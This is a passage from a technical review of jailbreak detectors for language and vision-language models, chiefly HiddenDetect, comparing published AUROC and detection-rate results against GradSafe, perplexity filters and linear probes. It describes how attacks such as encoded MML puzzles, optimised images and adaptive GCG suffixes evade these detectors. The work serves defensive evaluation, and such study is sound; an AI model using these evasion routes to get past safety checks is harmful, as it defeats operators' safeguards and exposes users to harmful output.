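| FigStep images | 0.846 | 0.577 |

FigStep was harder in both tests, which further supports the later column labels. It is unclear why the scores dropped in the retest. On MM-SafetyBench, the reason may be that the retest used more of the 13 scenarios. If HiddenDetect scored 0.5 on the three advice scenarios, which make up 24% of the benchmark, and 0.997 on everything else, its overall AUROC would be about 0.88. The extra scenarios could therefore explain much of the drop, but not all of it. They can't explain the drop on FigStep, where Jiang and colleagues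 already used all ten topics.

The ranking changed as well. GradSafe scored 0.851 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.680 on FigStep in the retest, ahead of HiddenDetect on both. The comparison isn't exact, because GradSafe ran on a different model, LLaVA-1.5. With the 13-billion-parameter versions of the same models, HiddenDetect scored higher on both. People who propose a new detector have an interest in the older ones doing badly, and this applies to both *JailDAM* and the original tests.

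One of the two limitations that Jiang and colleagues state is that HiddenDetect assumes unsafe prompts consistently produce distinct activation patterns. They accept that some attacks may escape detection, especially those that exploit subtle differences in the model's internal representations, and suggest adjusting the threshold dynamically. That could help when attacks score just below the threshold, but a threshold low enough to catch an attack that scores below most harmless queries would flag those queries too.

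The other limitation is that HiddenDetect only flags queries and doesn't correct the model's answers. A developer can easily work around this by refusing every flagged query, but that would also refuse any harmless queries the detector flags, and the paper doesn't report how many it flags.

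## On which attacks and models does the score fail?

Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on five attacks absent from its original results, and one of them defeated it completely on two of the three models. The models were LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and CogVLM-chat-v1.1, which Jiang and colleagues had also used, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Liang and colleagues were proposing a rival detector, so they had little reason to look for HiddenDetect's best settings, but some of its scores were still excellent.

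Each test compares attacks with 400 harmless image questions from a benchmark called SEED-Bench. The table gives HiddenDetect's AUROC:

| Attack | What it does | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | Encodes the request across image and text for the model to decode | 0.453 | 0.337 | 0.913 |
| JOOD | Transforms the input into an unfamiliar form | 0.958 | 0.851 | 0.886 |
| HADES | Combines constructed images with optimised changes | 0.998 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
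| VAJM | Optimises the image | 0.993 | 0.744 | 0.977 |
| UMK | Optimises the image and a text prefix | 0.931 | 0.533 | 0.968 |
| Average | | 0.866 | 0.676 | 0.941 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the attack tends to be less similar to the refusal direction than harmless queries are. On Qwen2.5-VL, a random MML attack scores higher than a random SEED-Bench question only 34% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on MML to 0.663 but lower it on JOOD to 0.149, so it wouldn't fix the detector.

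The failure on MML also depends on which MML prompts are in the test. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the same study, uses harmless questions from MM-Vet2, the successor to MM-Vet. HiddenDetect's AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 0.327 with 400 attacks but 0.579 with more than 2,300. With 400 queries on each side, the standard error is only about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. MM-SafetyBench, the source of the requests, has 1,680 questions, so the larger set must include some of them more than once. Perhaps it contains a different mix of encodings, some of which hide the request less well. HiddenDetect still did worse on MML than on any other attack tested on LLaVA.

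### Changing only the harmless queries

In the original study, Liang and colleagues repeated all the tests with harmless questions from MM-Vet2 and left the attacks unchanged. HiddenDetect's average AUROC over the five attacks moved a lot:

| Harmless queries | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 0.866 | 0.676 | 0.941 |
| MM-Vet2 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.820 |

The method seems to work very well on CogVLM and badly on Qwen2.5-VL when the harmless questions come from SEED-Bench, but the three models' averages are within 0.013 of one another when they come from MM-Vet2. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore comes from how they process the SEED-Bench questions.

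For all five attacks, the AUROC rose on Qwen2.5-VL and fell on LLaVA and CogVLM, as one would expect if only the harmless scores had changed. Although neither SEED-Bench nor MM-Vet2 contains harmful queries, Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states apparently point more towards the refusal words on SEED-Bench than on MM-Vet2, and those of LLaVA and CogVLM apparently do the reverse.

Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme change in *SelfGuard*, which also proposes a rival method. They varied the fonts, sizes and colours of FigStep's text images and hid parts of some of them. When they compared these attacks with harmless XSTest prompts drawn as images in the same style, instead of with MM-Vet questions, HiddenDetect's AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.170 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and from 0.967 to 0.592 on the 13-billion-parameter version. On the smaller model, the harmless prompt therefore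 scored higher than the attack in 83% of pairs.

This test changed the harmless queries in two ways at once. They were XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words, and they were now pictures of text. The accompanying instruction also differed from FigStep's. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.868 on typed XSTest prompts, so alarming words alone don't reverse the score when the attacks are just as direct. The reversal may need both a harmless query that sounds dangerous and an attack that hides its danger.

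In another test, Jing and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by altering the same 218 MM-Vet questions in different ways. On the smaller model, HiddenDetect flagged 44.5% of the questions when they were rewritten with safety-related expressions, 11.5% when a harmless role-play instruction was added, and 5.0% when image and text matched only loosely. On the larger model, it flagged 54.1% of the questions with safety-related wording. A likely cause is that HiddenDetect's list includes words about crime and danger.

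### Detection at 1% false alarms

These are the shares of attacks that HiddenDetect caught in Liang and colleagues' SEED-Bench tests when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms:

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JOOD | 58.0% | 8.3% | 40.3% |
| HADES | 95.3% | 20.5% | 77.0% |
| VAJM | 80.2% | 14.8% | 69.5% |
| UMK | 12.0% | 0% | 62.8% |
| Average | 49.1% | 8.7% | 49.9% |

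HiddenDetect's averages for LLaVA and CogVLM are nearly equal, but its weaknesses differ between the two models. On LLaVA, it catches almost every HADES attack but few UMK attacks. On CogVLM, it catches most attacks of both types.

The choice of harmless queries matters here too. In the revised study's tests with MM-Vet2, the average over the same five attacks was 31.9% on LLaVA, 16.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 14.9% on CogVLM, which had previously been the best of the three models and was now the worst.

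MML's AUROC of 0.913 on CogVLM is compatible with a detection rate of zero if all the attacks have nearly the same score. Suppose every attack scores exactly $s$. The AUROC is then the share of harmless queries that score below $s$, and the detector catches nothing until the threshold drops to $s$. At that point it catches every attack, and its false-positive rate is

$$1 - \text{AUROC} = 1 - 0.913 = 8.7\%$$

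MML prompts probably get HiddenDetect scores similar to one another, because they wrap every request in much the same long set of instructions. Liang and colleagues didn't publish the spread of HiddenDetect's scores, but in their own detector, the scores of MML attacks on CogVLM had a standard deviation of 0.011, compared with 0.044 to 0.143 for the other attacks.

The revised study also tested FC-Attack, which puts the harmful request in a flowchart. HiddenDetect's AUROC on LLaVA was 0.910, yet it caught none of these attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. By the calculation above, it would need a rate of about 9% to catch them. Its reported F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) implies that it caught roughly two-thirds of them when the threshold was set to flag 10% of a separate harmless sample. When attacks share a template, lowering the threshold slightly can thus take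 the detector from missing nearly all of them to catching most of them.

Lowering the threshold this far did not help with MML. HiddenDetect still caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models.

### Why a concealed request may leave no sign of refusal

In an MML attack, the model must solve a puzzle to recover the user's request. In the version Liang and colleagues describe, the model has to read mirrored text in an image, match it to a scrambled list of words, and then write content for the reconstructed title. They give this as a reason MML is the hardest attack for their own detector. They don't explain why HiddenDetect fails, but a similar explanation seems plausible.

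If the model solves the puzzle only while writing its reply, the hidden state at the last position of the query may not yet represent a harmful request, in which case we would not expect the refusal words to score highly. These studies did not measure when the model decodes the request. One could test this by recomputing the layer scores just after the model writes out the decoded title. If this explanation is right, the refusal score should rise there.

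Two results complicate the explanation. Liang and colleagues' trained detector uses hidden states from the same position and separates MML from MM-Vet2 questions on LLaVA with an AUROC of 0.965. The hidden states at the last position therefore do distinguish MML, but the detector may be picking up the puzzle format rather than the harm. CogVLM's AUROC of 0.913 could also come from the format. Testing harmless requests in the same encoding would settle this, but neither version of the study includes any.

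A harmful request can also be hard to recognise when it isn't encoded. Jing and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on SIUO, a benchmark where the image and the text are each safe but unsafe together, so the model has to work out what they imply in combination. The AUROC was 0.657 on the smaller LLaVA and 0.402 on the larger one. On the harder part of another benchmark, IDEATOR, the AUROCs were 0.727 and 0.472. The larger model did worse on both, which suggests that a stronger language model doesn't necessarily give a more useful refusal score.

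Optimised images are much less of a problem on LLaVA. VAJM changes the pixels but leaves a harmful request in the text, where the model can read it directly. Jing and colleagues tested images of this kind with three different limits on pixel changes and once with no limit. HiddenDetect's AUROC was about 0.98 on the smaller model and 0.95 on the larger one in all four tests. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' 0.993.

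On LLaVA, HiddenDetect seems to do best when the harmful request is explicit and worst when the model has to reconstruct or infer it. Qwen2.5-VL fits this pattern less well, with 0.744 on VAJM and 0.533 on UMK against SEED-Bench. The settings may partly explain this result. Liang and colleagues used HiddenDetect's default word list on all three models and scored Qwen2.5-VL at layer 24 alone. They don't report trying a list built from that model's own refusals.

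### GradSafe fails on different attacks

GradSafe, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, examines gradients instead of hidden states. A gradient shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would change its loss, the measure of error used in training. GradSafe uses safe and unsafe prompts to select the weights that seem most relevant to safety. It then measures the cosine similarity between a new query's gradients on those weights and reference gradients.

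Liang and colleagues used the version that needs no training on labelled jailbreaks. Its AUROCs against SEED-Bench are:

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| JOOD | 0.858 | 0.915 | 0.452 |
| HADES | 0.969 | 0.903 | 0.542 |
| VAJM | 0.768 | 0.987 | 0.904 |
| UMK | 0.056 | 0.966 | 0.875 |
| Average | 0.730 | 0.953 | 0.755 |

On LLaVA, GradSafe detects MML perfectly but almost always ranks UMK attacks as safer than harmless queries, while HiddenDetect fails on MML and scores 0.931 on UMK. GradSafe succeeds on MML on all three models and fails on UMK only on LLaVA. Liang and colleagues don't explain either result. The success on MML may again come from the puzzle format, which none of the harmless queries have.

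Because the two detectors fail on different attacks, it makes sense to flag a query if either of them flags it. Liang and colleagues did not test this, but their figures give a lower limit on how well it would work. With each detector set to 1% false alarms, the combination flags at most 2% of the harmless queries and catches at least as many attacks as the better detector does on each. For LLaVA, the average is at least

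$$\frac{100 + 59.3 + 95.3 + 80.2 + 12.0}{5} = 69.4\%,$$

compared with 49.1% for HiddenDetect and 56.8% for GradSafe. The same calculation gives 69.9% for CogVLM. On Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe alone catches 84.6% and is better on every attack, so HiddenDetect adds nothing to this lower limit. A fair comparison would also give each single detector a 2% allowance.

Computing gradients, as GradSafe does, takes more time or memory. On LLaVA, GradSafe took 0.85 seconds per query and HiddenDetect took 0.67. On Qwen2.5-VL, the times were almost equal, but GradSafe used so much memory that it needed four GPUs, while HiddenDetect ran on one.

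GradSafe is at least as sensitive to the choice of harmless queries. Its average detection rate on LLaVA at 1% false alarms was 56.8% with SEED-Bench, but only 10.7% in the revised study's tests with MM-Vet2. HiddenDetect's 31.9% is well above that, so which detector is better on LLaVA depends on which harmless queries are used to set the threshold.

### Other tests, and the models they leave out

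Liang and colleagues describe no step that removes attacks the model would have refused. Gan and colleagues tested only attacks that had succeeded, and HiddenDetect did worse. With at most 5% false alarms, it caught these shares:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV (a mixed collection) | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| FigStep | 55.2% | 62.4% |
| JAMLLM (optimised images) | 34.0% | 61.1% |

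JAMLLM belongs to the same family of attacks as VAJM. HiddenDetect caught 80.2% of VAJM attacks on LLaVA-1.6 with 1% false alarms. The model version, the exact attack and the harmless queries all differ, so the gap has several possible causes. One possibility is that successful attacks leave a weaker refusal signal, as Jiang and colleagues' plots suggest. GradSafe caught more than HiddenDetect in five of the six cases, all except JAMLLM on Janus-Pro.

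For FigStep attacks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, the published AUROC of 0.577 seems to be an outlier. Jing and colleagues report it in their main table, but it matches *JailDAM*'s figure and is probably copied from there. In a separate test in the same paper, with FigStep attacks from a different benchmark and harmless queries again from MM-Vet, they got 0.875, which is close to Jiang and colleagues' 0.846.

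*SALLIE* used a much stricter threshold for images, set to allow at most one false alarm on 1,000 harmless image questions (0.1%). At that threshold, HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep attacks. It caught 83% of direct harmful requests in text, with about 2% false alarms.

*SALLIE* also tested HiddenDetect on prompt injections, which are inputs meant to override an application's instructions. HiddenDetect missed 91% of those in images and 70% of those in text. This is less surprising, because a model may have no reason to refuse what an injected instruction asks for. A refusal score is therefore not a reliable defense against prompt injection.

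The newest models with HiddenDetect results in these studies are Qwen2.5-VL and Janus-Pro, both from early 2025. None of the studies ran HiddenDetect on an open-weight multimodal model from 2026, a reasoning model or an audio model. *SALLIE* tests Gemma 4, a 2026 model, but only with its own detector. The attackers in these tests also do not adapt to the detector, so detection rates could be lower against someone who knows how it works and designs queries to avoid it.

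## How does it compare with a perplexity detector when false alarms are limited?

A perplexity detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of random-looking characters, regardless of what the query asks for. HiddenDetect is usually better at ranking attacks above harmless queries. But when Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% in *Beyond AUROC*, a perplexity detector caught more attacks than HiddenDetect on three of four language models.

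### Perplexity and its windowed version

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define the perplexity of a text $x$ with $t$ tokens as

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Each $-\log p$ is the log-loss of one token, so perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss. Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, its cube root is 0.1, and the perplexity is $1/0.1 = 10$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.00005 instead, the perplexity would be 100.

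*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, a small early language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" has 1,045. Doubling a letter raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

Averaging over the whole text can hide a short improbable stretch. If a 20-token request with an average log-loss of 3 is followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with an average log-loss of 9, the overall average is 6 and the perplexity is 403. If the request is 180 tokens long and the gibberish is unchanged, the average drops to 3.6 and the perplexity to 37, well below that of "This film is good".

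Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, dealt with this by splitting the text into chunks of 10 tokens and flagging it if any chunk is too improbable. This is windowed perplexity. For windows of $w$ tokens, the score is the highest average log-loss in any window:

$$S(x) = \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i \in \text{window } j} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

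In the example, the short and long requests both score 9, provided that a window falls entirely within the gibberish.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured how much the windows help. They compared 1,012 attacks with optimised suffixes against 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexities. As intended, whole-prompt perplexity could not separate the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.51 on six models. Windowed perplexity reached 0.77 to 0.91 on the same prompts. These figures slightly overstate its performance because they use the best window size for each model, between 1 and 15 tokens. Windows of 20 tokens did worse because they mixed the suffix with ordinary text.

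### Improbable strings and fluent requests

Perplexity detectors became popular because of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that repeatedly swaps tokens in a suffix to make the model more likely to start a compliant answer. The resulting suffixes are usually gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas generated more than 1,400 prompts this way, and nearly 90% had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. The 79 human-written jailbreaks they collected had perplexities about as low as those of ordinary text. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in their test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

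With perplexity alone, the best threshold was about 1,000, which would flag "This film is goodd". Short prompts caused many of the false alarms, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times those of the attacks.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in the standard AdvBench collection, so the detector could not flag any of those requests. It still caught almost every GCG attack on five models. However, the windowed version also flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. The researchers considered losing about one in ten harmless queries unacceptable.

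A perplexity detector can catch a harmful request because of the odd string attached to it, but it can't catch the same request in plain English. HiddenDetect works best when the harmful request is explicit, and odd text affects its result only if it changes the scores of the refusal words.

### When the harmful words are inside the image

A perplexity detector for a vision-language model usually scores only the text, because image patches are not tokens in the vocabulary and the language model assigns them no probability. This is a serious limitation against attacks that put the request in the image.

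Two of the unsafe examples that Jiang and colleagues used to choose HiddenDetect's layers have identical text, and only the images show that one is about hacking and the other about illegal gambling. Both get the same perplexity score, as would a harmless query with the same text and an image that names baking bread. No perplexity threshold can therefore separate the harmless query from the unsafe ones. HiddenDetect can in principle, because the hidden state at the last position depends on the image as well as the text.

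A perplexity detector can still get a respectable AUROC on such a test, because the harmless queries usually have different texts. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the perplexity baseline got 0.683 on FigStep images with LLaVA. If that baseline scored only the text, it gave every attack the same score, and 0.683 means only that FigStep's fixed instruction was less probable than about 68% of the harmless questions, not that the baseline detected harm.

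The two obvious ways to bring the image into the perplexity score both look unpromising. The vision-language model could compute the probability of each text token given the image, which comes first in the sequence, but this would mostly measure how well the text fits the picture. Software could instead transcribe any writing in the image and add it to the text, but a heading about illegal surveillance is normal English and would look no more suspicious than one about baking.

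### Twelve kinds of attack on four models

Tehabsim and colleagues compared HiddenDetect with windowed perplexity and three other detectors on four text-only models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They used twelve families of published attacks. Some add an optimised suffix, some translate the request into Zulu or split it into parts, and others use persuasion, role-play or repeated rewriting by another language model. The attackers did not know about the detectors or adapt to them.

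For the main comparison, they set each threshold on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users, and measured false alarms on 500 others. One of the other detectors was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state at one layer. They trained it on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, with none of the test attacks among them. The table gives averages over the twelve families:

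| Model | Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| | Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| | Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| | Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| | Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | HiddenDetect | 0.626 | 0.8% | 9.4% |
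| | Windowed perplexity | 0.588 | 12.3% | 21.3% |
| | Linear probe | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | HiddenDetect | 0.930 | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| | Windowed perplexity | 0.521 | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| | Linear probe | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the perplexity detector catches more malicious queries than HiddenDetect on every model except Vicuna. At 5%, HiddenDetect is also well ahead on Llama-2, where its detection rate is six times as high as at 1%. HiddenDetect does badly on Llama-3 and Mistral at both rates.

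None of these detectors would give much protection alone. The linear probe's 41.6% on Llama-3 is the highest detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate for any detector that uses model internals, including the two that the table omits. The figures count all attack prompts, including some that would have failed anyway. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had called harmful, only 3 gave help that someone could act on.

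The actual false-positive rates were close to the 1% target. On Llama-2, the perplexity detector caught more attacks and flagged fewer of the 500 harmless prompts (3, compared with 6 for HiddenDetect). On Vicuna, the perplexity detector flagged 8 and HiddenDetect flagged 3. These differences therefore don't explain which detector did better on either model.

### How a near-chance AUROC can go with more catches

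The AUROC is the detection rate averaged over every possible false-positive rate. If $D(\alpha)$ is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 D(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

False-positive rates between 0 and 1% contribute at most 0.01 to this integral, so a detector that catches every attack in that range gains only 0.01 over one that catches none. Almost all of the 0.319 difference between HiddenDetect and perplexity on Llama-2 comes from false-positive rates too high for practical use.

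A rough calculation shows how the scores must be arranged. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity catches 17.1% of attacks at 1% false alarms, and those attacks outscore nearly every harmless prompt. For the overall AUROC to be 0.574, the remaining 82.9% must on average outscore this share of the harmless prompts:

$$\frac{0.574 - 0.171}{0.829} \approx 0.49$$

That is guessing. Perplexity makes about one attack in six obvious and is useless on the rest. The same calculation for HiddenDetect gives

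$$\frac{0.893 - 0.079}{0.921} \approx 0.88$$

The attacks that HiddenDetect misses typically score higher than 88% of harmless prompts, but not high enough to pass a threshold set at the 99th percentile of harmless scores. Many of them would be caught if the threshold were lowered to the 95th percentile.

### Much of perplexity's lead comes from one family

The detectors differ most on SAA (simple adaptive attacks), which combine a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. The table gives each detector's results on SAA and, by subtraction, its average on the other eleven attack families, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms.

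| Model | HiddenDetect: AUROC on SAA | HiddenDetect: SAA caught | Perplexity: SAA caught | HiddenDetect: other families caught | Perplexity: other families caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.765 | 0% | 100% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3 | 0.090 | 0% | 100% | 1.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral | 0.438 | 0% | 100% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Vicuna | 0.892 | 0% | 25.2% | 29.2% | 7.0% |

Without SAA, the two detectors are nearly equal on Llama-2. The perplexity detector still does better on Llama-3 and Mistral, but it catches less than a tenth of the other attacks.

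The way SAA builds its suffix may explain both detectors' results. Its random search looks for a suffix that makes the model comply, which probably lowers the scores of refusal words, and nothing in the search favours readable text. The attack would then be harder for HiddenDetect to catch and easier for a perplexity detector. Hu and colleagues' refusal-direction detector also missed nearly all attacks with optimised suffixes, which fits this explanation. On Llama-3, a harmless prompt even gets a higher HiddenDetect score than an SAA attack in 91% of pairs.

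On Vicuna, the perplexity detector catches 25.2% of SAA prompts at false-alarm rates of both 1% and 5%, so the prompts seem to fall into two groups, one with very high perplexity and one with ordinary perplexity. This could happen if the random search ended early for most of them. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in an unoptimised starter suffix of 20 exclamation marks could have a perplexity below 18. Tehabsim and colleagues do not explain the split.

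The 500 prompts behind the SAA result also vary little, because they all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix. Other families are small. Three of the twelve are versions of a persuasion attack with 100 prompts in total, yet they make up a quarter of every average. In the smallest, with 19 prompts, a single prompt changes the overall average by 0.4 percentage points, which is half of HiddenDetect's detection rate on Mistral.

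HiddenDetect can look much better when tested on a different attack. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 88% of GCG attacks at 10% false alarms, 83% at 5% and 52% at 1%, but only 3% at 0.1%. They do not name the model for this result. The 88% figure implies an AUROC of at least $0.88 \times 0.9 = 0.792$. HiddenDetect's AUROC on GCG in their main Llama-2 test was 0.786, so this was probably an easier case.

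### Does a threshold survive contact with real users?

A developer without a log of real queries might set the threshold on a public dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of tidy instructions written by a company's employees. They set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts and then applied it to two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. These are the actual false-positive rates:

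| Model | HiddenDetect, ToxicChat | HiddenDetect, WildChat | Perplexity, ToxicChat | Perplexity, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7.8% | 10.0% | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3 | 6.8% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 16.4% |
| Mistral | 2.6% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 16.6% |
| Vicuna | 9.8% | 12.0% | 17.4% | 16.4% |

HiddenDetect's thresholds carried over much better than perplexity's. Because only 200 prompts were used to set the threshold, an actual false alarm rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance. HiddenDetect exceeded that rate in three of the eight cases and perplexity in all eight. The linear probe also did worse than HiddenDetect, with false alarm rates of 12.4% to 19.8% on ToxicChat.

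The difference makes sense because real users make typing errors, paste code and switch languages, which makes their text less probable without making it harmful. The scores of refusal words should depend less on tidy writing. For the linear probe, the difference is also partly due to its training examples, which included Dolly prompts, so it gave those prompts unusually low scores.

False alarms also inflate the apparent detection rate. On Vicuna, HiddenDetect caught 77.2% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 52.9% with the ToxicChat threshold. But the Dolly threshold produced about twice the intended 5% false alarm rate. On Mistral, the Dolly threshold was too strict, and HiddenDetect caught only 3.7% of attacks, compared with 9.4% with the ToxicChat threshold.

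Setting thresholds on real messages mostly solves the problem, even if the messages come from another service. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat also beat Dolly's on ToxicChat. Adding more prompts is not the main remedy, since when Tehabsim and colleagues used the same number of prompts from ToxicChat and Dolly, one of the other detectors still did better with ToxicChat.

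False alarms may be more common with images than with text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on harmless queries about sensitive subjects, aiming for 5% false alarms on ordinary queries. It flagged 6% of the text queries, but 23.4% of the image queries on LLaVA and 11.5% on Qwen-VL. The text figure is probably too low, because they kept only sensitive prompts that the model had agreed to answer.

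### Layers chosen for another model

HiddenDetect's poor results on Llama-3 and Mistral may be due more to the settings than to the method. Following Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, Tehabsim and colleagues used an adaptation for text-only models that takes layers 16 to 29 on all four models. Jiang and colleagues had found that range on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, which contains a Vicuna model, and nobody reran the layer selection for Llama-3 or Mistral.

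All four models have 32 layers, so the chosen range exists in each, but refusal may not develop at the same depth. *The Geometry of Refusal* found that harmful and harmless queries split very late in Llama-3.1, a close relative of Llama-3. If Llama-3 behaves the same way, the split occurs at about layer 30, just after the chosen range ends. The list of refusal words may also be a weakness, because Llama-3 splits text into tokens differently from Vicuna and the study describes no new list.

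The results fit this explanation. HiddenDetect did best on Vicuna and second best on Llama-2, from which this version of Vicuna is derived. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that its average AUROC was highest on Vicuna (0.895) and lowest on Llama-3 (0.584), although their tests drew on the same collection of attacks and used the same layers. They also ran Jiang and colleagues' original code on LLaVA and got AUROCs of 0.877 to 0.968 on three sets of image attacks.

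Vicuna is therefore the most relevant of the four models for using HiddenDetect on LLaVA. On Vicuna, HiddenDetect caught more than three times as many attacks as perplexity at 1% false alarms, and it beat the linear probe at both thresholds despite having no trained weights. Of the five detectors, only Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' own MTK did better, catching 36.9% of attacks at 1% false alarms and 55.4% at 5%. Running the selection rule on Llama-3 and Mistral would take only a dozen example queries per model and would show whether the method itself fails on them or only the borrowed layers do.

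### Using both signals

Because the detectors catch different attacks, a developer could flag a query if either score exceeds its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues call perplexity a useful complementary signal but do not test a combination. Their figures still give a range for the combination's detection rate when each threshold is set for 1% false alarms. It would catch at least as many attacks as the better detector and at most the sum of the two. On Vicuna, the minimum is slightly higher than HiddenDetect's own rate, because HiddenDetect catches no SAA prompts and perplexity catches some.

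| Model | Caught by either, at least | Caught by either, at most | False alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.1% | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3 | 16.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Mistral | 12.3% | 13.1% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna | 28.9% | 35.3% | 2.2% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, adding HiddenDetect to perplexity is hardly worth the extra false alarms, at least with these layers. On Vicuna, adding perplexity to HiddenDetect gains 2.1 to 8.5 percentage points. HiddenDetect might gain as much from a threshold of 2%, but the study doesn't report this.

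The two thresholds need not be equally strict. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, perplexity's AUROC on SAA rounds to 1.000, so an SAA prompt has higher perplexity than at least 99.95% of harmless prompts on average. A much stricter perplexity threshold would probably still catch nearly all SAA prompts, and most of the allowance for false alarms could then go to HiddenDetect. Adding perplexity would take very little extra computation, because the pass through the model that produces the hidden states also produces the token probabilities.

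Adding a separate perplexity score also has the advantage of leaving HiddenDetect's scores unchanged, whereas adding missed attacks to a detector's examples can weaken its detection of other attacks. MTK compares each query with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with SAA-style prompts, MTK's detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but its average on the other attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA as well, and the average on the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

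The signals can also work in sequence. Jain and colleagues suggested passing improbable prompts on to other defences instead of rejecting them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this by sending only suspicious prompts to the safety classifier LLaMA Guard. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, windowed perplexity avoided 18.2% of the calls to one version of the guard, and their own method, which looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty, avoided 42.2%. A sequence saves computation and can reduce false alarms, but every attack that the first detector misses gets through. Windowed perplexity would be a poor first step for a vision-language model, since a FigStep query could pass it and never reach the second check.

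Perplexity can help against image attacks only if the text is unusual. UMK is the most promising case, because HiddenDetect missed most UMK attacks on LLaVA at a 1% false-alarm rate and a windowed perplexity score might detect their optimised text prefix. None of these studies tested this.

Combining the two detectors might also make them harder to evade. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave GCG a second objective of lowering the cosine similarity that HiddenDetect measures. With a threshold intended for 5% false alarms, HiddenDetect then caught 4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna, while 81% and 90% of the attacks, respectively, jailbroke the models. They did not measure the perplexity of the new suffixes. When Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to GCG's objective in 2023, only about 20% of the attacks got past the windowed detector, and the attack became much weaker. Newer attacks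 write fluent suffixes, so perplexity detectors are now easier to evade, but an attacker would have to evade both detectors at once and still jailbreak the model. With a vision-language model, the attacker can avoid most of that difficulty by keeping the text ordinary and optimising the image. Pixels are easier to optimise than words because they can change by tiny amounts, and a perplexity detector that reads only the text does not score them.

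## How does it compare with asking a model to judge the query or its own answer?

A language model can often identify what a query is asking for, which a perplexity detector cannot do. Self-evaluation uses this ability by asking the model to judge the query before answering it, or to judge its own answer afterward. A developer can also use a separate model for either check.

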